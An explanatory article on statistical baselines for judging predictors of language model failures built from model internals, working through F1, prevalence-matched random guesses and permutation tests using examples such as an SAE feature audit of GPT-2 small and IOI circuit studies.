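# Baselines for predictors built from model internals: always-positive, prevalence-matched random and single-feature

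## Predictors built from model internals and how they are scored

An interpretability-based predictor is a rule that uses something researchers have identified inside a neural network to forecast how the network will behave on a given input. The behaviour, or target event, is often a wrong answer, but it can be anything an observer can check afterwards, such as a refusal. The rule can be as simple as "when this component is active, the model will get the question wrong". Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Its researchers build such predictors partly because advance warning of a failure is useful, and partly because a forecast can test an explanation of how the model works.

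A predictor's score is hard to interpret on its own. If a model fails on nine inputs out of ten, a rule that always forecasts failure will be right 90% of the time, even though it can't tell failures from successes. Researchers therefore compare a predictor with a baseline, which is a simpler predictor run on the same data and scored by the same metric. Three baselines need very little computation. The always-positive baseline forecasts the target event on every input. The prevalence-matched random baseline forecasts it on randomly chosen inputs, as often as the event occurs. The single-feature baseline applies one threshold to one measured quantity.

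### What researchers read off a model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes lists of numbers through a stack of layers to predict the next token. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular input are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from a running list of numbers at each token position and adds its result to that list, which is called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it runs on a laptop, the list has 768 numbers.

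A person can seldom put a name to any one of those numbers. Single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of thing at once, and so do attention heads, the components that move information from one token position to another, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one attempt to get around this. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

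x ≈ b + f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + …

Each v is a fixed direction, each f(x) is zero or positive, and b is a constant. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once, so most of the f(x) are zero on any given input. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature, which is active on an input when its f(x) is above zero. Features often come with a short label, which is typically written by another language model and may be wrong.

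In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define a circuit as the part of a model's computational graph responsible for some behaviour. To isolate one, they replace the output of everything outside it with an average value and check that the behaviour remains.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. Most probes are linear, so they take a weighted sum of the activations and turn it into a score. Because a probe is trained on labelled examples of the target event, it can forecast that event well without anybody knowing why. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, because probes pick up correlations in the activations, and the correlated variables may not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

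### Why forecast behaviour at all

Some of these predictors are built for practical reasons. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on activations at the end of a prompt to predict, before the model generated any output, whether it would solve a mathematics or coding problem. The probes were then used to choose which of several models should receive each problem. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a similar use for prompts with corrupted text. A probe on an early layer estimates the risk that the model will fail to recover the right answer, so an operator can reserve resource-intensive interventions for the riskiest inputs.

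Predicting a network's behaviour is also a scientific goal. Sharkey and colleagues define the field's aim as understanding a network's decision-making, by which they mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) traces the link between explanation and prediction to the philosophy of science and notes that machine-learning researchers already judge explanations by the accuracy of the forecasts they make possible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this link to test the explanations that language models give of their own answers. If an explanation is faithful, an observer who has read it should be better at guessing the model's answer to a slightly altered question.

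Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, explain why forecasts on new inputs matter so much. A translation model trained only on examples of male doctors might have a neuron that makes it choose the masculine article in Spanish. The neuron might detect doctors or it might detect men. Both readings fit every sentence in the training data, so checking them there can't show which is right. They lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor, and only the first implies that the model infers gender from profession.

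The benchmark *Pando* (2026) tests forecasting on language models fine-tuned to follow decision rules over ten named fields, so the true rule behind every answer is known. An agent sees ten example inputs with the model's answers and must predict the model's answers on new inputs. Some agents also receive the output of an interpretability tool on the same ten examples. The baseline is the accuracy agents reach with the examples alone, and the tool gets credit only for improving on it.

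Indirect object identification (IOI) is an example of this with a real circuit. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that produces most of this behavior. They described it as a three-step algorithm that finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

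If that description is right, the model should make more mistakes when an extra sentence repeats Mary's name as well, because the algorithm then discards both names. Wang and colleagues built such prompts, and GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This result supports the explanation, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the same weakness without the circuit, given enough effort.

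This success is weaker if the algorithm is taken literally. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that when both names are repeated, the algorithm has no names left and cannot answer. Yet by their estimate GPT-2 small still favours the right name on about 89% of such prompts. A rule that predicted failure whenever both names were repeated would have been wrong on more than three quarters of the prompts that Wang and colleagues built. Running the circuit in isolation predicted the model's behaviour no better. The circuit solved the new prompts almost perfectly, while the full model got worse at them. Nainani and colleagues traced the gap to the isolation procedure, which cuts the paths from every name except the one that the circuit has to suppress. The explanation was right about the direction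 of the change but badly wrong about its size, and predictions have to be scored to show that difference.

### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

Researchers score a predictor on a data set of N inputs for which they know what the model did. The inputs on which the target event occurred are the positives, even when the event is a failure. Their share of the data set is the prevalence, q. The predictor flags some of the inputs as positive, and the share it flags is the flag rate, r. Every input then falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix.

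| | Target event occurred | Target event did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual metrics either combine these counts in different ways or measure how well the predictor ranks the inputs, without a fixed yes-or-no threshold.

| Metric | Formula or reading |
|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP): the share of flagged inputs on which the event occurred |
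| Recall | TP / (TP + FN): the share of positives that the predictor flagged |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN): the harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N: the share of all inputs that the predictor called correctly |
| ROC AUC | The probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative; 0.5 for a guess |
| PR AUC | The area under the curve of precision against recall; about q for an uninformative ranking |

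Precision and recall trade off against each other. A predictor that flags only the case it is most confident about may have perfect precision but miss nearly all the positives. Flagging more cases will catch more positives but also produce more false alarms. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that stays close to the lower of the two. With precision 1.0 and recall 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is only 0.18. F1 does not include true negatives, but accuracy does, so the two metrics can differ widely for the same predictor when positives are rare.

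F1 also has a second form that makes its dependence on q and r visible. The flagged inputs number TP + FP, or rN, and the positives number TP + FN, or qN. Adding the two gives the denominator of F1, so

F1 = 2(TP / N) / (q + r).

Changing how often a predictor flags can therefore change its F1, and the same flagging rate will produce different scores on data sets with different prevalence.

The flag rate also limits recall. If a predictor flags fewer inputs than there are positives, its recall can be at most r / q. When the probes in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* flagged the riskiest 10% of inputs, they caught between 16.4% and 33.4% of all failures, depending on the model. A random 10% of inputs would catch about 10% of the failures. If half of the inputs had been failures, even a perfect predictor could have caught only 20% of them at that flag rate.

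ROC AUC and PR AUC need a predictor that gives each input a number, such as a probe's output or the activation strength of an SAE feature. Raising the threshold for a positive prediction tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses, and each metric summarises performance across all thresholds. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the share of negatives that the predictor wrongly flags. One probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained, for the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had an average ROC AUC of 0.84 across three sets of mathematics problems. Given one problem that the model solved and one that it failed, the probe would rank them correctly about 84% of the time. This figure does not show where an operator should set the threshold or how many false alarms would follow.

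### One feature as a forecast of failure

The audit of GPT-2 small in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) is small enough to work through by hand. It used 300 IOI prompts, generated from four sentence templates with varying names, objects and places. For each prompt, the model wrote three tokens, always choosing the most probable one, and the first token that was a word counted as its answer. A trial was a success only if the answer was exactly the name of the indirect object. GPT-2 small succeeded on 239 prompts and failed on 61, so the prevalence of failure, the target event, is 61 / 300, or 0.203.

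That failure rate depends heavily on how the audit defines failure. According to Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, the audit's accuracy of 79.7% is within the range reported in the original IOI study, but that study, by Wang and colleagues, measured performance differently. It found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the subject's name 99.3% of the time but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. A model can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still write some third word, which the audit counts as a failure. The prompts also differ, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a predictor of failure in the audit's sense predicts something much more common than a mix-up between the two names.

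Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for signs of failure inside the model by passing the residual stream at the input to layer 8 through an SAE with 24,576 features. They averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens of the prompt, then compared failed trials with successful ones. Feature 17,491 had the largest standardised difference, 2.93 pooled standard deviations, with a mean activation of 10.28 on failed trials and 0.18 on successful ones. It was active on 42 of the 61 failed prompts and 3 of the 239 successful ones.

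These counts are enough to turn the feature into a predictor. Let "feature 17,491 is active" be the forecast "the model will fail":

| | Model failed | Model succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 42 (TP) | 3 (FP) | 45 |
| Feature inactive | 19 (FN) | 236 (TN) | 255 |
| Total | 61 | 239 | 300 |

The flag rate is 45 / 300, or 0.15. The scores below are arithmetic from the audit's counts:

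- Precision = 42 / 45 = 0.933
- Recall = 42 / 61 = 0.689
- F1 = 84 / (84 + 3 + 19) = 84 / 106 = 0.792
- Accuracy = (42 + 236) / 300 = 0.927

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi report a ROC AUC of 0.839 for this feature, averaged over five splits of the data. The on-off rule alone gives almost the same value. With ties counted as half, its ROC AUC is the average of its recall and the share of successful prompts it leaves unflagged, (0.689 + 0.987) / 2 = 0.838. Knowing how strongly the feature is active therefore seems to add almost nothing to knowing whether it is active.

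When this predictor flags a failure, it is nearly always right, and it identifies more than two thirds of the failures using one feature out of 24,576. These results look impressive, but they are probably inflated, because the feature was chosen for separating these same 300 prompts better than any other feature did. Also, 236 of the predictor's 278 correct predictions are for prompts on which the feature was inactive and the model succeeded, as it usually does. F1 excludes those predictions and is still 0.792, but interpreting that score requires knowing what F1 a simpler rule would get on the same prompts.

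## The always-positive baseline

The always-positive baseline predicts failure on all 300 prompts. It catches all 61 failures and raises 239 false alarms, so its F1 is 122 / (122 + 239), or 0.338. Feature 17,491 scored 0.792 on the same prompts, so how common failures are doesn't explain most of its F1. Anyone who knows how often a target event occurred can make this comparison without access to the model.

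### Its scores at any prevalence

A predictor that flags every input has a flag rate of 1. It has no true negatives or false negatives, because both require an unflagged input. The qN positives all become true positives, and the other (1 − q)N inputs become false positives. Its scores follow from these counts:

- Precision = qN / N = q
- Recall = qN / qN = 1
- Accuracy = qN / N = q
- F1 = 2qN / (2qN + (1 − q)N) = 2q / (1 + q)

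The always-positive baseline has an ROC AUC of 0.5 because it gives every input the same score, so every comparison is a tie. The table lists its F1 and accuracy beside those of the always-negative baseline, which flags nothing.

| Prevalence q | Always-positive F1 | Always-positive accuracy | Always-negative F1 | Always-negative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
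| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

An F1 of 0.6 would be far above the always-positive baseline in the first row and below it in the third. In *What makes a good F1 score*, Grüne describes a classifier at a travel company that sorted activities into categories with an F1 of 0.56. The product team wanted to know whether that was good. Only about 1% of the activities were positives, so 0.56 was far better than the 0.02 that flagging all of them would have scored. Grüne also shows that random guessing, whatever its probability of guessing positive, cannot have a higher expected F1 than always guessing positive.

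The always-negative baseline has no true positives, so its F1 is zero at every prevalence. Its accuracy is 1 − q, which is high when positives are rare. In the GPT-2 small audit, predicting success on every prompt would be right 79.7% of the time, and predicting failure on every prompt would be right 20.3% of the time. The feature's accuracy of 0.927 therefore has to be compared with the 0.797 from always predicting success, and its F1 of 0.792 with the 0.338 from always predicting failure.

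The majority-class baseline always predicts the more common outcome, so it is identical to always-negative when q is below one half and to always-positive when q is above it. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in language model output, lists always-positive and majority-class as separate baselines. A comparison against the majority class alone can be uninformative. If failures are the minority and the metric is F1, the majority-class baseline scores zero, and a predictor that catches a single failure will beat it.

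### What it takes to beat it

Any predictor other than always-positive leaves some inputs unflagged. This removes false alarms but may also miss positives, and F1 goes up only if the unflagged inputs contain few enough positives. Suppose a predictor leaves a positives and b negatives unflagged. It then has qN − a true positives, and the number of flagged inputs plus the number of positives is N + qN − a − b. Its F1 is higher than that of always-positive when

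2(qN − a) / (N + qN − a − b) > 2qN / (N + qN),

which simplifies to

a / (a + b) < q / (1 + q).

The left side is the share of unflagged inputs on which the target event occurred. The right side is half the always-positive F1. So a predictor beats this baseline exactly when its negative forecasts are wrong less often than q / (1 + q). In the audit, that limit is 61 / 361, or 0.169. Feature 17,491 was inactive on 255 prompts, and the model failed on 19 of them, a share of 0.075, which is well below the limit. A rule that left prompts unflagged at random would be wrong on about 0.203 of them, so it would score below the baseline.

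The limit q / (1 + q) is always lower than q, so a predictor can be informative and still have a lower F1 than always-positive. Grüne gives an example with 100 inputs, of which 80 are positives. The predictor flags 44 inputs and is right about 40 of them, a precision of 0.91, where guessing would give 0.80. But 40 of the 56 unflagged inputs are also positives, a share of 0.71, which is well over the limit of 0.44. The predictor's F1 is 0.65, so anyone who cared only about F1 would do better to flag everything, which would score 0.89.

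The result also depends on which outcome counts as positive. When Grüne swaps the two labels in this example, the same forecasts score about 0.42 and the always-positive baseline scores 0.33, so the predictor now beats the baseline. Researchers who report beating this baseline should therefore state which outcome they counted as positive and how common it was.

### Reading a leaderboard

SemEval is a series of competitions in which teams build language-processing systems for a shared data set. One 2022 task was to detect patronising or condescending language about vulnerable groups in news paragraphs. The first subtask was to decide whether a paragraph contained any such language, and the second was to identify which of seven categories of it were present. For the second, the organisers averaged the F1 scores across the categories. *SATLab at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (Bestgen, 2022) describes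 an entry that used only short sequences of characters and words. It came 54th of 79 on the first subtask and 24th of 49 on the second.

Bestgen points out that it isn't obvious whether a mean F1 of 0.256 is acceptable. To find out, Bestgen computed the F1 of always predicting positive, which is 2q / (1 + q) for prevalence q, citing Grüne, and called it the "Best Guess". The competitors did not know the test set's prevalence, so Bestgen obtained the value by submitting answers that marked every paragraph as positive.

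| Entry | Subtask 1, F1 | Subtask 2, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.651 | 0.469 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.491 | 0.104 |
| SATLab | 0.427 | 0.256 |
| Best Guess (always-positive) | 0.153 | 0.041 |

The Best Guess score of 0.153 on the first subtask implies that about 8.3% of its test paragraphs were positives. The 0.041 on the second may be a slip, because Bestgen also gives SATLab's gain over the Best Guess there as 0.205, which implies a Best Guess of 0.051. SATLab scores lower on the second subtask than on the first, but its score there is at least five times either Best Guess figure, compared with less than three times the Best Guess on the first. These short sequences, called n-grams, carry some information about condescension in both subtasks, but Bestgen concludes that it isn't enough to do the task well.

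The organisers' baseline, built on the pretrained language model RoBERTa, scored exactly zero in four of the seven categories. An always-positive baseline would have beaten it in all four, because marking every paragraph as positive scores above zero in any category with at least one positive.

### When a fitted baseline scores zero

Zeros like these can make a new method look better than it is. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) tried to forecast when language models would misread figurative language. In two of their five data sets, TroFi and MOH-X, the model must decide whether a verb is metaphorical or literal. The forecasts used the probabilities that the model assigned to the input tokens, rather than its answer or hidden activations. These probabilities show, for instance, how surprising each word was in context.

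For comparison, Mi and colleagues fitted classifiers to three simpler summaries of the same probabilities, such as the average log-probability of the input. For each summary, they used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and a small neural network. For Llama-3.1-8B on TroFi, all six combinations of summary and classifier had an F1 of zero. They concluded that these summaries are too coarse to capture the failures.

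Mi and colleagues treat errors as the positive class, so an F1 of zero means the classifier caught no errors. If correct answers were the positive class, a classifier that never predicted an error would have a high F1.

The F1 of zero likely has little to do with the features. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 37.2% of TroFi, and a logistic regression fitted to a weak feature will give every input a probability of error close to that average. If the cut-off is the usual 0.5, no input reaches it and the classifier matches the always-negative baseline. The feature might still rank errors above correct answers more often than chance, but we can't tell from F1 alone.

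The table includes always-positive scores calculated from the accuracies that Mi and colleagues report for their three largest models. "Best fitted baseline" includes classifiers fitted to all three summaries at once, and "best new method" is the highest score from any version of the proposed features.

| Data set and model | Share of errors | Best fitted baseline, F1 | Best new method, F1 | Always-positive, F1 |
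|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroFi, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| TroFi, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| TroFi, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| MOH-X, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| MOH-X, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| MOH-X, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The new method scores higher than the fitted baselines in every row, by more than 0.3 on TroFi, but lower than always-positive in every row. Much of the reported improvement is due to baselines that had collapsed.

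The new features may still be useful. On DICE, a data set of idioms, the best version scored an F1 of 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B, while always-positive would have scored 0.46. The low scores on TroFi and MOH-X may also come from the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off far enough makes any classifier that outputs a probability flag everything, so a score below the always-positive baseline shows that the cut-off was a poor choice for F1. A fairer test would use cut-offs chosen for F1 on separate data, for both the new method and its baselines.

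When errors are common, the opposite collapse produces high F1 scores. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 59.8% of PUB 14, a data set about references such as "Washington" for the US government. Four of the six classifiers fitted to a single summary scored 0.748, the same as always-positive. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B was right on only 2.2% of another data set, ConMeC. All the fitted baselines and the new sentence-level features scored 0.989 there, again the same as always-positive. Mi and colleagues had to leave out some even smaller models because they got every answer wrong, which left nothing to predict and would have given always-positive a perfect F1.

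### Circuits that always give the right answer

Researchers who test circuits face a related problem, although they seldom use F1. They often run a circuit in isolation and measure its agreement with the full model, which is the share of prompts on which both choose the same answer. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the circuit also agrees with the model when the model is wrong.

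On IOI, an error meant that GPT-2 small preferred the subject's name to the indirect object's. This is a much narrower definition of failure than the audit's, and such errors occurred on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on the 99.1% of prompts the model got right, but would reproduce none of the 884 errors. This circuit is the always-positive baseline for predicting success, at a prevalence of 0.991, and the always-negative baseline for predicting failure. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a circuit explains how an accurate model behaves.

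Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately on the prompts the model got right and the prompts it got wrong. They tested the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found manually, along with circuits from three automated methods. When average values replaced everything outside a circuit, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the correct prompts but only 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors. The manually found circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

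The model's preference for its answer tends to be narrow when it makes an error, so a small disturbance could flip the error to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct prompts on which the preference was equally narrow. The hand-built circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of those correct prompts, but on only 14.8% of the errors.

They then searched for attention heads missing from the hand-built circuit, added them at particular positions, and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The table gives each circuit's agreement with the model and its F1 as a predictor of the model's failures, where a circuit predicts failure whenever it chooses the wrong name itself. The overall agreement and the F1 scores are calculated from the reported figures.

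| Circuit | Agreement, all prompts | Agreement, correct prompts | Agreement, errors | F1 for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (always-negative for failure) | 99.1% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Hand-built circuit | 98.6% | 99.3% | 14.2% | 0.150 |
| Extended circuit | 98.7% | 98.9% | 75.1% | 0.504 |
| Always wrong (always-positive for failure) | 0.9% | 0% | 100% | 0.017 |

Both real circuits have lower overall agreement than a circuit that always answers correctly. The extension recovered 137 errors but lost 106 correct prompts, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000, so overall agreement barely changed even though agreement on errors rose fivefold. F1 for failure increases with this improvement, and both real circuits score far above the 0.017 from always predicting failure.

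Some of that improvement could come from making the circuit more error-prone in general, so Zhang and colleagues included controls. They shifted the hand-built circuit's output towards the subject's name until it lost as many correct prompts as the extension did. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. Random extensions with a matching structure reproduced 17.3% to 41.3%.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on correct prompts and on errors alongside the difference between them. The difference alone can mislead. On a second task, completing the documentation of Python functions, they changed how they disabled the rest of the model, and the difference for one circuit narrowed from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points. Most of the narrowing came from a fall in agreement on correct prompts, from 77.1% to 47.2%, and the circuit reproduced only slightly more errors than before.

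## The prevalence-matched random baseline

The prevalence-matched random baseline flags about as many prompts as there were failures but chooses them at random. In the GPT-2 small audit, it is a closer comparison for feature 17,491, which flags 45 of the 300 prompts, than the always-positive baseline, which flags all of them. The random baseline's expected F1 is 0.203, compared with 0.338 for always-positive and 0.792 for the feature. Rich Data's *The surprisingly good performance of dumb classification algorithms*, a blog post about classifiers that ignore their inputs, likens this baseline to a pregnancy test that returns the right number of positive results but assigns them at random.

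### Two ways to draw the flags

The simplest method, the independent draw, makes a separate random choice for each input:

```
for each input i:
    u = random number between 0 and 1
    flag[i] = (u < q)
```

The number of flags varies between runs. With 300 prompts and q = 0.203, it averages 61 with a standard deviation of 7.

The fixed-count draw flags exactly as many inputs as there are positives:

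```
P = number of positives in the data set
chosen = P different inputs, picked at random
for each input i:
    flag[i] = (i is in chosen)
```

A quick way to do this is to copy the column of true outcomes, shuffle it, and use the shuffled column as the forecasts.

Three expected scores are the same for both methods. Every flagged input is a random member of the data set, so it is a positive with probability q, and expected precision is q. Every positive has a probability q of receiving a flag, so expected recall is also q. A forecast is correct if the input is a positive and has a flag, which has probability q², or if it is a negative and has no flag, which has probability (1 − q)². Expected accuracy is therefore

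q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q).

This is 0.5 when q is one half and higher for every other value of q. It is 0.676 in the audit and would be 0.980 if only 1% of inputs were positives, even though the guess contains no information about any particular input.

The expected F1 takes more care to compute because F1 is a ratio of two counts that can both vary. In the fixed-count draw, the number of flags and the number of positives are both qN. The denominator of F1 is their sum, 2qN, so F1 = 2TP / 2qN = TP / qN. Precision and recall also equal TP / qN, so all three scores are equal in every draw. The expected number of true positives is q × qN, so the expected F1 is exactly q.

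In the independent draw, the denominator of F1 changes with the number of flags. Extra flags raise the expected F1 by less than the same number of missing flags lowers it, so the average is slightly below q. For the audit, the average is about 0.2027 and q is about 0.2033. The fixed-count draw is still easier to work with because its whole distribution has a simple formula.

### The spread of scores on the audit

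The fixed-count draw is like drawing 61 balls from an urn of 300, of which 61 are red, without putting any back. Each red ball is a hit, or true positive. van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, analyse random guesses of this kind for any number of flags. The number of hits follows the hypergeometric distribution. For K flags, the probability of exactly s hits is

C(P, s) × C(N − P, K − s) / C(N, K),

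where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The average number of hits is KP / N, and the variance is K × q × (1 − q) × (N − K) / (N − 1). The last factor is there because the draw can't pick the same input twice, which makes the results vary less than they would with independent picks.

In the audit, N = 300 and both P and K are 61:

- Expected hits = 61 × 61 / 300 = 12.4
- Variance = 61 × 0.203 × 0.797 × 239 / 299 = 7.9
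- Standard deviation = 2.8 hits

F1 here is the number of hits divided by 61, so it averages 0.203 with a standard deviation of 0.046. About 70% of draws have between 10 and 15 hits, or an F1 between 0.16 and 0.25. Roughly 4% of draws have 18 or more hits, and about as many have seven or fewer. To match the feature's F1 of 0.792, a random choice of 61 prompts would need at least 49 hits, about 13 standard deviations above the average.

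Once the number of flags is fixed, the number of hits determines all four cells of the confusion matrix. Van de Bijl and colleagues use this to show that most common metrics, including precision, recall, accuracy and F1, are linear functions of the hits. Their averages and standard deviations can therefore be calculated from those of the hits, without simulation. A few metrics, such as the geometric mean of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged, are not linear and are easier to estimate by simulating many draws.

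### From repeated draws to a p-value

Many random draws produce a null distribution, which is the spread of scores expected from a predictor whose flags are unrelated to the target event. The p-value is the probability that such a predictor would score at least as well as the real one. A predictor that flags 61 of the 300 prompts needs at least 18 hits for a p-value below 0.05. Its F1 must therefore be at least 18 / 61, or 0.295, which is almost 50% higher than the average for random guessing.

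A researcher who simulates the null distribution counts how many of m random draws score at least as well as the predictor. If that count is b, the obvious estimate of the p-value is b / m, but this can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the correct value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the predictor is only guessing, its score is one more draw from the same distribution as the m random scores. Ignoring ties, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so the chance that it beats all m random draws is 1 / (m + 1). A p-value of zero would wrongly imply that this cannot happen.

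The difference is small for one test but serious for thousands. Phipson and Smyth describe a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each. Even if no gene has any effect, around 30 will have b = 0. If their p-values are recorded as zero, those genes will pass any correction for multiple testing, because multiplying zero by 30,000 still gives zero. The same mistake in a search through 24,576 SAE features could produce up to about 25 false discoveries.

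*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the draws all produce different arrangements of the data, none of them the original. Researchers usually draw each arrangement independently, so repeats can occur. Phipson and Smyth show that the formula then gives a p-value slightly above the exact one, which makes the test conservative. Hits are whole numbers, so ties with the predictor's score are common, and counting every tie in b is also conservative.

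The number of draws limits how small the p-value can be. With 999 draws it cannot go below 0.001, however good the predictor is. The Python library scikit-learn has a function for this kind of test, *permutation_test_score*, which uses 100 shuffles by default. In the example that accompanies it, a classifier scores 0.810, the shuffled data average 0.505, and the p-value is 0.010. That is the lowest value 100 shuffles allow (1/101), so it shows only that no shuffle matched the classifier's score.

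### Fair coins and rate-matched guesses

The flag rate of a random guess affects its score even though the flags carry no information. With flag rate r, a random guess has an expected qrN hits, and the second form of F1 given earlier, 2(TP / N) / (q + r), becomes

F1 = 2qr / (q + r).

If a fraction q of the inputs is positive, a predictor that flags a fraction r of the inputs at random has an expected F1 of 2qr / (q + r). This formula is exact when the number of flags is fixed and a close approximation when the predictor makes a separate draw for each input. Setting r = q gives the prevalence-matched value, q, and setting r = 1 gives the always-positive value, 2q / (1 + q).

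A fair coin has r = 0.5, whatever the prevalence. People often call it "random guessing" without further explanation, but in the audit it would flag 150 prompts and have an expected F1 of 0.289, well above the prevalence-matched 0.203. The order reverses when positives are in the majority. At a prevalence of 0.9, the coin has an expected F1 of 0.643 and the prevalence-matched guess 0.9, so a paper that compares its predictor with a coin at that prevalence uses a very weak baseline.

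A rate-matched guess copies the predictor's own flag rate. Feature 17,491 flags 45 prompts, so its rate-matched guess flags 45 at random.

| Predictor | Flag rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-matched guess | 0.150 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.173 | 0.708 |
| Prevalence-matched guess | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.676 |
| Fair coin | 0.500 | 0.203 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.500 |
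| Always-positive | 1.000 | 0.203 | 1.000 | 0.338 | 0.203 |
| Feature 17,491 | 0.150 | 0.933 | 0.689 | 0.792 | 0.927 |

The first four rows have the same precision because none of them distinguishes failures from successes. They differ in recall, F1 and accuracy only because they have different numbers of flags.

The prevalence-matched guess gives the score of a guesser who knows only how common failures are. It is the same for every predictor tested on a data set, so a table needs only one row for it. The rate-matched guess shows whether a particular predictor's flags identify failures better than the same number of random flags would. The two baselines are close for feature 17,491, but they can lead to different conclusions about a predictor that flags too few inputs. For example, Grüne's predictor flagged 44 of 100 inputs when 80 were positives. Its F1 of 0.65 is below the prevalence-matched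 value of 0.80, which would suggest that it is worse than guessing. However, a random choice of 44 inputs would have an expected F1 of only 0.57. The predictor's 40 hits are 2.4 standard deviations above the 35.2 expected by chance, so its flags do carry information, but it flags too few inputs.

*Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) shows how much the counts can matter. It examines whether word representations from the language model BERT can be used to predict the properties that people associate with a concept. One of its baselines replaces the whole table of properties with random numbers. Another, called Shuffle, gives each concept randomly chosen properties but keeps the original number, so a concept with four real properties gets four random ones. Neither table contains information about the concepts, yet the Shuffle properties were significantly easier to predict than the random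 numbers. The paper points out that this does not mean BERT represents the shuffled properties better. A method that beat only the fully random baseline might have done so because the real data are sparse.

### Shuffling the predictions

A researcher can produce a rate-matched guess without knowing the flag rate, by shuffling the predictor's answers among the inputs. For the feature, this means that 45 "fail" forecasts and 255 "succeed" forecasts land on random prompts. Repeating the shuffle gives a null distribution with the right number of flags every time:

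```
b = 0
repeat m times:
    shuffle the flags among the inputs
    if F1(shuffled flags) >= F1(original flags):
        b = b + 1
p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)
```

Shuffling the true outcomes instead of the flags has the same effect, because only the pairing between them matters. The choice between precision, recall, F1 and accuracy doesn't affect the p-value either. Every shuffle has 45 flags and 61 failures, so all four scores rise with the number of hits and rank the shuffles in the same order.

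In the audit, a shuffle gets 9.2 hits on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the feature gets 42. The hypergeometric probability of 42 or more hits is about 9 × 10⁻³³, too small to measure by simulation. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi report the same number, p = 8.79 × 10⁻³³, from a different comparison, using Fisher's exact test, which is based on the same distribution. They split the prompts by whether the object changing hands was "the keys", and found that the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and 19 of the other 255, which gives the same four counts as the feature's confusion matrix.

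Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the feature's score, even if we multiply the p-value by 24,576 to account for searching all the features. But the test depends only on the four counts, so it can't distinguish a predictor that reads the model's internal state from one that detects a word in the prompt.

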